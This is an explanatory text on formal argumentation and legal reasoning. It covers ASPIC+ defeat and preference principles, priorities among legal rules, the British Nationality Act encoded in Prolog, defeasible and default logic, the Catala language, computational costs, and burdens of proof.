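An argument can attack another only through its final conclusion. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), Modgil and Prakken explain that otherwise every extension of an attacking argument would also be an attacker. Suppose John's lawyer extends B, which attacks A, to conclude that John's insurer owes nothing. That conclusion contradicts nothing in A, so the longer argument adds no new attack.

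### From attack to defeat

An undercutting attack always succeeds. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the part of the argument it targets is stronger than the attacker. So if X and Y rebut each other and neither is stronger, each defeats the other, as with the two experts.

With D2 ranked above D1 and D4 above D3, this gives the arrows used above: B defeats A, C defeats B, and G defeats C.

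Modgil and Prakken ignore strength in undercutting attacks because such an attack already amounts to a preference for not drawing the inference. Letting B survive C because D2 outranks D3 would contradict that preference. Anyone who thinks D2 should apply to John needs an argument against C, such as G.

Which arguments stand also depends on how a system treats ties. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, sort evidence for a language model by drawing an arrow from the more credible of two conflicting items to the less credible one. If the two are equally credible, they draw no arrow, so the items can both be in the grounded extension even though they contradict each other, whereas ASPIC+ would leave both out.

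### The professor who snores

A priority between D1 and D2 is enough to compare A with B, because each argument contains only one rule. Comparing longer arguments requires a way to rank arguments based on a ranking of their rules.

The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules in each argument, those nearest its conclusion. If neither argument contains a defeasible rule, it compares their ordinary premises. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and all the ordinary premises, and an argument is weaker only if it ranks lower in both comparisons. If neither argument has ordinary premises, it compares only the rules, and if neither has defeasible rules, it compares only the premises.

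Both principles may have to compare sets with several members. Under elitist comparison, a set Γ is weaker than a set Γ′ if some member of Γ ranks below every member of Γ′:

Γ ◁ Γ′ if there is an X in Γ such that X < Y for every Y in Γ′

An empty set is never weaker than another set, and any non-empty set is weaker than an empty one. An argument without uncertain elements is therefore never the weaker of two arguments.

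Modgil and Prakken illustrate the difference with a professor who snores in a university library. The ordinary premises are that he snores and that he is a professor. There are three defeasible rules:

- L1: a person who snores misbehaves. Snores ⇒ Misbehaves
- L2: the library may deny access to a person who misbehaves. Misbehaves ⇒ AccessDenied
- L3: the library may not deny access to a professor. Professor ⇒ ¬AccessDenied

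From lowest to highest, the rules rank L1, L3, L2. The premise that he snores ranks below the premise that he is a professor. The argument for excluding him uses L1 and then L2, and the argument for admitting him uses L3.

| Principle | Argument for excluding him | Argument for admitting him | Weaker argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last link | L2 | L3 | Admitting, because L3 < L2 |
| Weakest link: rules | L1 and L2 | L3 | Excluding, because L1 < L3 |
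| Weakest link: premises | Snores | Professor | Excluding, because Snores < Professor |

The library may exclude him under the last-link principle, but under the weakest-link principle the argument for excluding him is weaker in both comparisons, so he may stay.

The second result depends on how the premises are ranked and how sets are compared. If the premises were unranked, neither argument would lose both comparisons, so they would defeat each other and the grounded extension would leave the question open. The same happens under "democratic" comparison, Modgil and Prakken's alternative, in which Γ is weaker than Γ′ if every member of Γ ranks below some member of Γ′. L2 does not rank below L3, so the rules for excluding him are no longer the weaker set.

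Modgil and Prakken report that some researchers prefer the last-link result here, because the conflict is between L2 and L3, which are rules about access, while L1 only settles what counts as misbehaviour. But intuition favours the weakest-link result in another example with the same structure and rankings. Somebody born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scottish people presumably like whisky, but people who love fitness presumably do not. It seems reasonable to conclude that a fitness lover born in Scotland does not like whisky, because doubt about whether he is Scottish carries over to the conclusion that he likes it. So the last-link principle may suit legal and other norms, and the weakest-link principle may suit reasoning about facts.

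John's case supports Sartor's use of the last-link principle for law. Under the weakest-link principle, A would be weaker than B only if P1 also ranked below P2, and there is no reason to think evidence of the damage is less reliable than evidence of incapacity. Without that ranking, A and B would defeat each other, and the second row would have no verdict. Treating the facts as axioms would avoid this, because only the rules would be compared.

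Under the last-link principle, however, an argument that rests on a very doubtful witness can defeat one that rests on solid documents, because most legal arguments begin with evidence and end with a rule, and the principle compares only the rules. This does little harm if the court first decides which facts are proved and then compares the rules.

### Where legal priorities come from

The traditional maxims for conflicts between laws are *lex superior* (the higher authority prevails), *lex posterior* (the later law prevails) and *lex specialis* (the more specific law prevails).

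Sartor calls these principles formal because one can apply them without considering whether either law is good. Lawyers can also argue about the substance of the rules, for example that one does more to promote an important value.

The maxims do not cover every conflict. D2 is not strictly more specific than D1, since people can lack capacity without damaging anything, and nothing in the example makes D2 the later rule or gives it higher legal authority. Its negative wording is the best formal reason for ranking it above D1.

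The maxims can also conflict with each other. If a statute contains D3 and a court later creates D4, D4 prevails under *lex posterior* and John is not liable, but D3 prevails under *lex superior* and he is. A fixed ranking of the rules would hide this dispute, even though the outcome of the case depends on it.

In *Argument-based extended logic programming with defeasible priorities* (1997), Prakken and Sartor let priorities be the conclusions of defeasible arguments. A proof is a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent. An argument is justified if the proponent can leave the opponent without a reply, whatever the opponent tries. In the third row, Tom's lawyer puts forward A, John's lawyer answers with B, Tom's lawyer replies with C, and John's lawyer has no reply. Once D4 is law, John's lawyer can answer with G, and the two sides may then argue about whether D4 outranks D3.

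Prakken gives a fuller example, about a newspaper that wants to report on a politician's health. One side argues that newspapers may not publish private information without consent. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister, that the disease might affect her work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. These two arguments block each other. The first side then argues that the disease is unlikely to affect her work, and that privacy takes priority when an effect is unlikely. If this argument stands, so does the original one, and the newspaper may not publish.

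The other side can still attack the priority argument, for instance by claiming that even a small risk justifies publication when the official is important. So it has to pass the same test as any other argument.

Sartor includes such arguments in the graph by evaluating the arrows as well as the points. A standing argument that X prevails over Y removes the arrow from Y to X. In John's case, an argument from *lex posterior* removes the arrow from C to G, so G and B stand. An argument from *lex superior* removes the arrow from G to C, so C and A stand. If the two arguments block each other, both arrows remain and there is no verdict. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* extends Dung's abstract theory in a similar way, by adding arguments that express preferences between other arguments.

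To resolve the deadlock, one party could argue that authority matters more than date. This is another priority argument, this time about the maxims, and the other party could attack it in turn. If the parties run out of such arguments without settling the question, Sartor says that a judge has to choose between the conflicting arguments about the law, because courts presume that judges know the law. The theory identifies the arguments in conflict but doesn't determine which one the judge should choose.

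### Keeping the conclusions consistent

All the rules in John's case are defeasible. Strict rules, such as definitions, can cause trouble. Modgil and Prakken consider a man who wears a ring, and so is presumably married, and who is a party animal, and so is presumably a bachelor:

- M1: WearsRing ⇒ Married
- M2: PartyAnimal ⇒ Bachelor
- M3: Married → ¬Bachelor

The argument from the ring continues through M3 to the conclusion that the man is not a bachelor. This rebuts the argument that he is one, but under the last-link principle the attack fails because M1 ranks below M2. The argument that he is a bachelor cannot attack back, because "not a bachelor" is the conclusion of a strict rule. No argument defeats another, so the grounded extension contains both the argument that he is a bachelor and the argument that he is not.

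Adding the reverse of each strict rule, which logicians call its transposition, removes the contradiction. If married people are never bachelors, then bachelors are never married (Bachelor → ¬Married). The argument from partying now leads to the further conclusion that the man is not married. This rebuts the argument from the ring at the step that uses M1. The rebuttal succeeds because M2 ranks higher, so the conclusion that the man is a bachelor stands.

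Caminada and Amgoud proposed four requirements in 2007 to rule out such results. As Modgil and Prakken state them for ASPIC+:

1. If an argument stands, so do all its sub-arguments.
2. Anything that follows by strict rules from the accepted conclusions is also an accepted conclusion.
3. No two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
4. No contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

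If attacks on the conclusions of strict rules were allowed, a stable extension could violate the second and fourth requirements while meeting the third. The argument that the man is a bachelor could then attack the argument that he is not. If all the rules and premises were equally strong, one stable extension would contain the conclusions that he is married and that he is a bachelor, but not the conclusions that follow from them by definition.

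Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ meets all four requirements under three conditions. The strict rules must include their transpositions or have an equivalent property, the axioms must not lead to a contradiction, and the ranking of arguments must be "reasonable" in a technical sense. The last-link and weakest-link rankings both meet this last condition. If there are no strict rules or axioms, as in John's case, the requirements hold for any ranking.

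Meeting them does not guarantee every desirable property. In *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning*, Li, Oren and Parsons (2016) found that ASPIC+ is not "cumulative", which earlier logicians had considered the minimum requirement for an interesting system of nonmonotonic reasoning. A cumulative system must, among other things, keep all its other conclusions when an accepted conclusion is added to the premises.

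The snoring professor violates it under the weakest-link principle. At first, the conclusion that he misbehaves stands because nothing attacks it, and the conclusion that he may stay also stands. Adding "he misbehaves" to the knowledge base as a premise creates a new argument for excluding him that uses L2 but not L1. Since L2 ranks above L3, this argument defeats the one for letting him stay, so the conclusion that he may stay is no longer justified.

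This looks like a flaw in a logic, but it is less strange in law. If a disciplinary panel has formally found that the professor misbehaved, the library no longer has to establish whether snoring counts as misbehaviour. That was the weakest part of the argument, so it makes sense that the argument is stronger without it.

### What the graph leaves out

One objection to Dung's approach is that lawyers argue about the content of arguments, which the graph leaves out. Modgil and Prakken accept that the abstract theory gives no guidance on how to build arguments or decide which ones attack each other. If somebody leaves out an attack, the grounded extension will be correct for the graph, but the graph will not match the actual dispute.

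They discuss an example in which this produces a contradiction. An expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and is therefore expensive. A three-year-old says that it is not a Stradivarius. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the expert's final conclusion is about the price, so the expert's argument does not attack the child's. The child's attack fails because the expert's argument is stronger. With only these two arguments in the graph, neither defeats the other, so both stand.

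Modgil and Prakken reply that the graph is missing an argument. The expert's case contains a sub-argument concluding that the violin is a Stradivarius, which rebuts and defeats the child's argument. ASPIC+ includes this sub-argument automatically because it constructs every argument that the premises and rules allow. In case people overlook arguments, Modgil and Prakken also propose defining a conflict-free set as one with no attacks among its members, even failed ones, so that the expert's and the child's arguments could never stand together.

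This is a good reply to the objection that formal argumentation must ignore content. The graph is only the last stage, and the earlier stages can contain a lot of law. In one of Sartor's examples, a patient's case against a doctor depends on reading a vague provision to mean that doctors are liable for harm unless they show they were not at fault. The argument for this reading is that it encourages doctors to take care. The doctor can attack that argument by claiming that the reading would make doctors too cautious to treat patients well. Both arguments belong in the same graph as the evidence about what happened.

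ASPIC+ cannot check whether the contents of an argument are right, such as whether D2 is a fair reading of the Italian code or whether anyone has left out an exception. Somebody has to supply the premises, rules and rankings before a program can work out which arguments stand. TOAST, a web tool for ASPIC+, lets users choose between the last-link and weakest-link principles and checks whether there is an acceptable argument for a given conclusion.

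## Writing statutes as rules a computer can run

In July and August 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri, working without expert legal help, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules that a computer could run. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the project, which researchers still cite as the pioneering attempt to run a statute as code. Most of the Act's exceptions were easy to write, but one gave the opposite of the intended result. Later logics and programming languages handle exceptions more directly.

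### The British Nationality Act as a program

The rules are in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Without some details about dates, section 1(1) of the Act becomes:

- x is a British citizen if x was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and x has a qualifying parent.
- x has a qualifying parent if a parent of x was a British citizen when x was born.
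- x has a qualifying parent if a parent of x was settled in the United Kingdom when x was born.

The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for rules with that conclusion and tries to establish their conditions using other rules, stored facts or answers from the user. In a sample session, it prompts the user to enter where Peter was born, who his father is and whether his father was a citizen. The user can ask why it needs an answer or how it reached its conclusion, and it displays the rules it used.

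The Act also contains vague terms, such as "good character". The program leaves these as open conditions, so it may answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. A version with about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The complete translation had about 500 rules.

### Negation as failure

Section 11(1) made certain people British citizens on the day the Act took effect, and section 11(2) contains an exception. The program's rule for section 11(1) therefore ends with the condition "not [section 11(2) prevents x from becoming a citizen]". Prolog handles this "not" by negation as failure, which means that "not Q" holds when every way of showing Q fails. This is safe under the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false.

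John's case fits this pattern:

- Liable(x) if CulpablyDamages(x, y) and not Excused(x)
- Excused(x) if Incapable(x) and not Barred(x)
- Barred(x) if IncapableByFault(x) and not IncapableByChronicCondition(x)

These rules give all four verdicts. In the third row of the liability table, the program can't show that John's condition is chronic, so his own fault bars the excuse and he is liable. In the fourth row it can, so the excuse stands. But if the program answers "no" when asked whether John is liable, it has only failed to show that he is. It gives the same answer whether the law excuses him or nobody has written down the rule that makes him liable.

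The method goes wrong on section 1(2), which covers abandoned babies. If someone finds a newborn abandoned in the United Kingdom, the law treats the child as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". The natural translation includes the condition "not [x was not born to a qualifying parent]".

Suppose nobody knows who the parents are, and both uses of "not" mean negation as failure. The program can't show that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby was not born to one. The condition then fails, and the baby doesn't get citizenship under this section, although the Act is meant to grant it.

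The outer "not" should mean that something has not been shown, and the inner "not" that something is false. Sergot and colleagues repaired the rule by replacing the inner condition with a positive one, that both parents are known and neither qualifies. If a parent is unknown, the program can't establish this, so the baby is a citizen. To establish that a known parent does not qualify, the program has to ask the user, because checking every way a parent could be a citizen or settled was impractical.

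The baby's citizenship is defeasible. If the parents turn up later and neither qualified, the conclusion that the baby is a citizen no longer follows. The Act has no provision for withdrawing the citizenship in that case, and Sergot and colleagues suspect that its drafters never considered the possibility.

Kowalski (1989), in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, identified the general problem that negation as failure treats a program's rules as the complete list of ways to reach a conclusion, whether or not anyone intended this. A program that contains only the rules above would conclude that a manufacturer is not liable for a defective motorbike, because it has no rules on product law. Kowalski proposed using negation as failure only where somebody has declared the list complete. The Act sometimes does this itself, as when section 37(4) provides that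 nobody can be a Commonwealth citizen or British subject except under the Act.

Prolog rules also can't have negative conclusions, which statutes often contain. Under section 40(5), the Secretary of State may not take away a person's citizenship unless satisfied that keeping it would not be good for the public. Kowalski shows that if one writes this as "if the minister has deprived a person of citizenship, the minister was satisfied", the program infers from the minister's action that the minister was satisfied, so the provision doesn't restrict the minister at all. Kowalski solves this by adding the missing condition to every rule that permits deprivation. But this is the same rewriting that the defenders of purely deductive law proposed, and it makes the program follow the text of the statute less closely.

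### Defeasible logic

Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, lets rules have negative conclusions and keeps exceptions separate from the rules they limit. Maher (2001), in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, lists its five ingredients:

- Facts are indisputable statements, such as "Tweety is an emu".
- Strict rules (→), such as "emus are birds".
- Defeasible rules (⇒), such as "birds fly".
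- Defeaters, written with ⤳, can block a conclusion but never support one. If an animal is heavy, it might not fly, but its weight alone doesn't show that it can't.
- The superiority relation, written with >, ranks rules that have opposite conclusions. It must not contain cycles.

The logic produces four kinds of result about a statement q. "+Δq" means that q follows from the facts and strict rules alone, and "−Δq" means that the logic has established that it does not. "+∂q" and "−∂q" are the corresponding results for defeasible proof. Writing ~q for the opposite of q, we can conclude +∂q if we already have +Δq, or if all of these conditions hold:

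1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q has conditions that are all defeasibly proved.
2. We have −Δ~q, so the opposite is not definitely provable.
3. Every rule s for ~q, including defeaters, fails in one of two ways. Either we have −∂a for some condition a of s, or there is a strict or defeasible rule t for q whose conditions are all defeasibly proved and t > s.

The test for −∂q is the reverse. We need −Δq and at least one of the following: (1) every strict or defeasible rule for q has a condition that we have shown to be unprovable, (2) ~q is definitely provable, or (3) some rule for ~q has all its conditions proved and no rule for q that might apply is superior to it.

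Sartor's D3 and D4 need a small change, because they are about whether D2 applies, and in this logic a rule's conclusion cannot be about another rule. We can add a statement, ExcuseApplies, that is true by default:

- E0: ⇒ ExcuseApplies(x)
- E1: CulpablyDamages(x, y) ⇒ Liable(x)
- E2: Incapable(x), ExcuseApplies(x) ⇒ ¬Liable(x)
- E3: IncapableByFault(x) ⇒ ¬ExcuseApplies(x)
- E4: IncapableByChronicCondition(x) ⇒ ExcuseApplies(x)

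The rankings are E2 > E1, E3 > E0 and E4 > E3. As before, E4 becomes law only in the fourth row.

The third row, in which John damaged the car while incapable through his own fault, works like this:

1. The three facts are definitely provable, so they are also defeasibly provable.
2. No fact or strict rule settles liability or the excuse, so we have −Δ for both statements and their opposites.
3. E3 applies, and its only opponent is E0, which it outranks. This gives +∂¬ExcuseApplies.
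4. E0 is the only rule for ExcuseApplies, and it does not outrank E3. This gives −∂ExcuseApplies.
5. E1 applies. Its only opponent, E2, has a condition that we have just shown to be unprovable. This gives +∂Liable.

In the fourth row, E4 applies and outranks E3, so we get +∂ExcuseApplies. E2 then applies and outranks E1, which gives +∂¬Liable. The first two rows also give the right results, because E2 fails without incapacity, and no rule that conflicts with E0 applies when there is incapacity but no fault.

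D3 has to remove D2 to reinstate the argument for liability. If D3 were instead a defeater against the conclusion that John is not liable, IncapableByFault(x) ⤳ Liable(x), it would block D2's conclusion, but D2 would still apply and still outrank D1. The logic then couldn't conclude that John is liable either.

### What happens to an unresolved conflict

*On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic* (Lam, Governatori and Riveret, 2016) considers a criminal trial with two equally strong pieces of evidence. One suggests that the defendant was responsible, and the other that he was not. A person who was responsible is presumably guilty, but by default a defendant is not guilty. No rule has priority over another.

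The logic can't prove that the defendant was responsible, so the rule from responsibility to guilt doesn't apply under the proof condition above, and the default gives a verdict of not guilty. Logicians call this ambiguity blocking, because the conflict over responsibility doesn't carry over to guilt. Under ambiguity propagation it does, and the logic proves neither "guilty" nor "not guilty".

In *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues (2000) switch from blocking to propagation by changing the third proof condition. An opposing rule now counts if its conditions are supported, meaning that a chain of reasoning leads to them and no superior rule has beaten that chain, even if another chain leads to the opposite. Propagation allows fewer conclusions, which Antoniou and colleagues say may be preferable when a wrong one would have serious consequences.

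A criminal court has to give a verdict, so blocking seems right for deciding guilt but less suitable for deciding the consequences of the verdict. In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) add a rule that people found not guilty get compensation for a wrongful accusation, and a weaker default that nobody gets any. Blocking would award the defendant compensation even though the evidence was evenly balanced. Propagation would leave both guilt and compensation undecided.

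Their solution lets a rule specify how each of its conditions must be proved. The compensation rule requires "not guilty" to be proved under propagation, which is impossible here. Compensation itself is decided under blocking, so the weaker default prevails and the defendant gets nothing. Choosing the method rule by rule makes sense because one trial can raise questions that need different treatment.

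### A doctor, two experts and two systems

The grounded extension in ASPIC+, the framework from the previous section, treats unresolved conflicts differently. *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning* (Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, 2019) compares the two systems on a malpractice case. A doctor who harms a patient must pay damages unless it is proven that she was not negligent, and following medical guidelines counts as being careful. One expert, Mark, testifies that Doctor Mary harmed the patient, and another, Edward, testifies that she followed the guidelines.

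| Stage | Defeasible logic | ASPIC+, grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| The rules for and against liability are unranked | No verdict | No verdict |
| The rule against liability ranks higher | Not liable | Not liable |
| Mark also testifies that Mary did not follow the guidelines | Liable | No verdict |

In the last row, Mark and Edward contradict each other about whether Mary followed the guidelines. Defeasible logic can't prove that she did, so it discards the rule against liability, and nothing opposes the argument that she is liable. In ASPIC+, the argument based on Edward's testimony becomes one of Prakken's "zombie arguments" and still blocks the argument for liability.

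Defeasible logic's verdict, which Calegari and colleagues call surprising, is the right one for the rule as they state it. Mary is liable unless somebody proves that she was careful, and two experts who cancel each other out don't prove that. To get this result in ASPIC+, one would also have to specify who loses when the evidence is balanced, which is the subject of the next section.

The systems also differ when several rules support the same conclusion. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a general and a bishop order a crusader to kill an enemy, while a captain and a priest order him not to. The general outranks the captain, and the bishop outranks the priest, but the army and the church are not ranked against each other. Defeasible logic concludes that the crusader should kill the enemy because each order against killing loses to some order in favour, which researchers call team defeat.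 In ASPIC+, the general's order and the priest's defeat each other, as do the bishop's and the captain's, so the grounded extension contains no answer.

Earlier work had shown that Dung's grounded extension corresponds to a version of defeasible logic with ambiguity propagation and without team defeat. So the two approaches differ more in settings such as these than in their account of what defeasible reasoning is.

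### Duties, permissions and making up for a breach

Many statutes say what people must or may do. Defeasible deontic logic adds three operators for this: [O] for obligatory, [F] for forbidden and [P] for permitted. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, take an example from an Australian code for telephone companies. A company must not close a customer's complaint, but it may do so if the customer consents. With slightly shorter names, the rules are:

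- K1: Complaint(x) ⇒ [O] ¬Close(x)
- K2: Complaint(x), Consent(x) ⇒ [P] Close(x)

K2 is superior to K1, so if the customer consents, the permission in K2 defeats the duty in K1 and the company can close the complaint without breaking a rule. If the company closes it without consent, K1 still applies and the company has violated it.

A logic without these operators could confuse the two situations. When a bird doesn't fly, we conclude that it is an exception to the rule that birds fly, but we can't excuse the telephone company in the same way. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (van der Torre, 2013) treats failing to do one's duty as a violation unless a more specific duty overrides it, because otherwise criminals could excuse their behaviour as an exception.

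The law also says what to do after a violation. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) uses the operator ⊗ for compensatory duties, which arise when someone violates an earlier duty and which make up for the violation. Suppose the code required a company that wrongly closes a complaint to reopen it. We could then replace K1 with:

Complaint(x) ⇒ [O] (¬Close(x) ⊗ Reopen(x))

The company must not close the complaint, and if it does, it must reopen the complaint. John's liability has a similar structure, since he had a duty not to damage Tom's car and now has a duty to pay for the damage. Some duties that follow a violation do not compensate for it. For example, a company that must report its own breach to a regulator does not make up for the breach by doing so.

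### Default rules and the tax code

Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, is an older way to formalise rules with exceptions. A default rule has the form

a : b₁, …, bₙ / c

It means that if a holds, and each of b₁ to bₙ is consistent with what is known, we may conclude c. For John, one such rule is:

CulpablyDamages(John, Tom) : ¬Incapable(John) / Liable(John)

In the first row, nothing shows that John lacked capacity, so he is liable. In the second row, he is known to have lacked capacity, so the rule no longer applies.

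Default logic can produce several extensions, which are alternative sets of conclusions. If one default supports q whenever q is consistent with what we have already concluded, and another does the same for ¬q, we can apply either default, but applying one blocks the other. Given the corresponding pair of defeasible rules, defeasible logic draws neither conclusion.

*A Logic for Statutes*, by the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky (2017), argues that statutes have this form even after lawyers agree on what all the words mean. Its main example is section 163 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which the court in *Voss v. Commissioner* summarised. The section first makes interest on debt generally deductible. Subsection (h) then bars individuals from deducting personal interest, but excludes certain interest on home loans from "personal interest". A homeowner who stopped reading at that bar could wrongly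 conclude that the interest on a home loan is not deductible.

Lawsky uses a version of default logic that ranks the rules. Suppose the weaker rule is that people who live in the United States can presumably read, and the stronger rule is that children under six presumably can't. Henry lives in the United States and is five. We apply the stronger rule first and conclude that he can't read. The weaker rule would contradict this, so we skip it.

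Lawsky claims that this approach makes priorities explicit, makes statutes easier to turn into code and helps drafters find mistakes. When Congress amends one subsection of section 163, a programmer who uses default rules can change just the matching part of the program. With strict rules, a single amendment can affect several rules, as D4 did in the rewritten version of John's case.

### How Catala evaluates exceptions

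Catala is a programming language for statutes built on ranked default logic. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed it with lawyers and describe it in *Catala* (2021). Its programs place each paragraph of law next to the code that implements it. For example, section 121 of the US tax code lets a person who sells their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their income, or up to $500,000 for some married couples who file jointly. In Catala, the programmer defines the limit as $250,000 and then adds an exception that sets it to $500,000 for those couples.

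To find the value of a definition, Catala first evaluates all its exceptions:

1. If exactly one exception applies, Catala uses its value.
2. If two or more apply, Catala reports a conflict error and the program stops.
3. If none applies and the definition's own condition is true, Catala uses the definition's own value.
4. If none applies and the condition is false, the result is empty.

An exception can have exceptions of its own, which Catala evaluates in the same way. John's excuse could look like this:

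- Excused: false
  - Exception, if he lacked capacity: true
    - Exception, if the incapacity was his own fault: false
      - Exception, if it comes from a chronic condition: true

The program can then define John as liable if he culpably caused damage and is not excused. Attaching the same chain of exceptions directly to "liable" would be a mistake, because Catala evaluates exceptions before the general condition. If John had taken the drugs, the exception for fault would make him liable even if he had damaged nothing.

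Merigoux and colleagues regard a conflict error as a sign of either a programming mistake or a fatal flaw in the law. This is sensible if one exception sets a limit of $500,000 and another sets it at $300,000. But *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on automatic testing of Catala programs, notes that two exceptions conflict even if they give the same result. Suppose we add self-defence as a second, unranked exception to "Excused: false". If John was incapable and acted in self-defence, both exceptions set "Excused" to true and the program stops, whereas a lawyer would just say that he has two good defences. The programmer can avoid the error by combining the two conditions or ranking one exception above the other.

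Merigoux and colleagues also used Catala on French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. This is better evidence for the method than a toy example would be. However, Catala is meant for areas such as taxes, benefits and pensions, where the law leaves relatively little to interpretation.

### What the reasoning costs

Defeasible logic takes unusually little computation. Maher proved that a program can find every conclusion of a propositional theory, one without variables, in time proportional to the theory's size. The method first replaces defeaters and rankings with ordinary defeasible rules, which enlarges the theory by at most a constant factor. It then simplifies the theory as it settles each statement.

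Default logic is much harder to compute than defeasible logic. A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, and 30 independent conflicts can produce 2³⁰ extensions, which is more than a billion. Defeasible logic leaves each conflict unresolved instead of creating separate extensions for it.

| Problem | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Conclusions in propositional defeasible logic | Linear in the size of the theory |
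| Grounded extension of a given argument graph | Polynomial |
| Cautious reasoning with very simple ("Horn") defaults | co-NP-hard |
| Cautious reasoning in full default logic | Π₂ᵖ-hard |

No known method solves a co-NP-hard problem quickly in every case. Researchers believe a Π₂ᵖ-hard problem would remain difficult even for a machine that could solve any problem in NP instantly.

The comparison is a little unfair to default logic, which allows any logical formula as a fact or in a rule. Defeasible logic also loses some of its advantage when rules contain variables, as nearly all legal rules do, because a rule about every x has to be replaced with a separate copy for each person or thing. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) describes a variant that takes linear time without variables but exponential time for arbitrary theories. This is no problem for a liability case with a few people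 but might be for a national benefits system. Catala avoids the search through extensions because every definition has its own fixed tree of exceptions.

Human time is often the bigger burden. Horner and colleagues report anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages of law a day, and that burnout is a serious concern. A later section covers attempts to have language models write the rules.

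### Whether encoding settles disputes it should leave open

Alice Abreu and Richard Greenstein, two other tax scholars, objected to Lawsky's approach in a 2018 review for Jotwell, an online journal. Lawsky begins after lawyers have resolved the ambiguities in a statute, but Abreu and Greenstein think resolving them is the core of interpretation. In their view, resolving ambiguities, deciding which rules the statute contains and deciding which rules take priority all require choices between competing values. They also argue that many tax provisions are standards rather than rules, so applying them depends on all the circumstances. For instance, no ranking of default rules can determine whether a fan who catches a record-breaking home-run ball, or a person whose spouse gives them a haircut, has received "gross income".

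The British Nationality Act program shows how easily someone encoding a statute can settle a legal question. The Act doesn't say when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. Sergot and colleagues thought its wording pointed to the time of birth, but they chose the day someone finds the baby because the exact time of birth is usually unknown. They described this choice as an approximation, but a person using the program would see only a date.

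Defenders of encoding can reply that a program can leave conditions such as "good character" for a person to judge, and Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to laws that require little judgment. Writing the code can also reveal hidden questions. To encode section 121, Merigoux's team had to specify how long a year is and whether the periods of owning and living in a home must overlap. A regulation defines the year as 365 days, and they read the section as not requiring any overlap. Both decisions are in the code, where a lawyer can find and challenge them.

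This is a good reply for section 121, where most of the work is arithmetic and there are few open questions. It is much weaker for "gross income". A program that asks the user whether the baseball counts as income avoids giving a bad answer only by leaving the whole problem to the user.

Disputed priorities are harder to leave open, at least in Catala, because the programmer fixes the order of exceptions in advance. If lawyers disagree about whether D4 outranks D3, the programmer has to pick one ranking or let the program stop with an error. One could instead run the program once with each ranking. If the verdicts differ, as they do for John in the fourth row, a judge has to decide which ranking is right; otherwise, the dispute doesn't affect the case.

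## Who must prove the exception

On Duarte d'Almeida's account, nobody has to prove that an exception is absent, but somebody has to show that it is present. When the evidence is uncertain, the verdict can depend on who bears that burden.

In Sartor's example of Tom's motorbike, Italian product law requires the producer to show that it was not at fault. The table compares this rule with one that requires Tom to show that the producer was at fault.

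| Evidence about fault | Producer must disprove fault | Tom must prove fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | Liable | Not liable |
| Stronger that the producer was careful | Not liable | Not liable |
| Evenly balanced | Liable | Not liable |
| Stronger that the producer was careless | Liable | Liable |

The two rules give the same result whenever the evidence favours one side. In *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation*, Calegari, Riveret and Sartor (2021) mention two reasons for moving a burden from one party to the other. One side may be better able to supply the evidence, and the weaker side may need protection. Both reasons apply to the motorbike case, since the producer has the design records and Tom does not.

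### Three burdens of proof

Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, define three burdens by asking who loses:

- Burden of production: who loses an issue if nobody offers any evidence on it?
- Burden of persuasion: who loses it in the end if the evidence is balanced?
- Tactical burden: who would probably lose it if the trial stopped now?

The law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion, while the tactical burden depends only on how the argument is going. Meeting the burden of production takes little evidence, roughly enough for reasonable people to disagree about the issue. If a party in a common-law trial doesn't produce that much, the judge decides the issue against that party without sending it to the jury. The burden of persuasion usually requires proof that a fact is more probable than not in a civil case, and proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal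 one.

In civil cases, the same party usually has both legal burdens on an issue: producing evidence and persuading the court. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor give the example of a plaintiff who claims that a contract exists. He must produce evidence of an offer and an acceptance and persuade the court of both. If the defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted, she has both burdens on the question of her insanity, so the contract stands if the evidence on that question is evenly balanced.

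Criminal cases split the burdens. The defence only has to produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that there was none. Prakken and Sartor follow the issue through a murder trial:

| Latest move | Production, for self-defence | Persuasion, against self-defence | Tactical burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prosecution proves killing and intent | Defence | Prosecution | Defence |
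| A witness says the victim threatened the accused with a knife | Met | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| Another witness says the accused had time to run away | Met | Prosecution | Defence |
| The defence shows that this second witness is the victim's friend | Met | Prosecution | Prosecution |

Only the tactical burden shifts between the parties. Some lawyers say the burden of production shifts too, but Prakken and Sartor think they are confusing it with the tactical burden. Once the judge accepts that the knife testimony is enough to raise the issue, the burden of production has been met.

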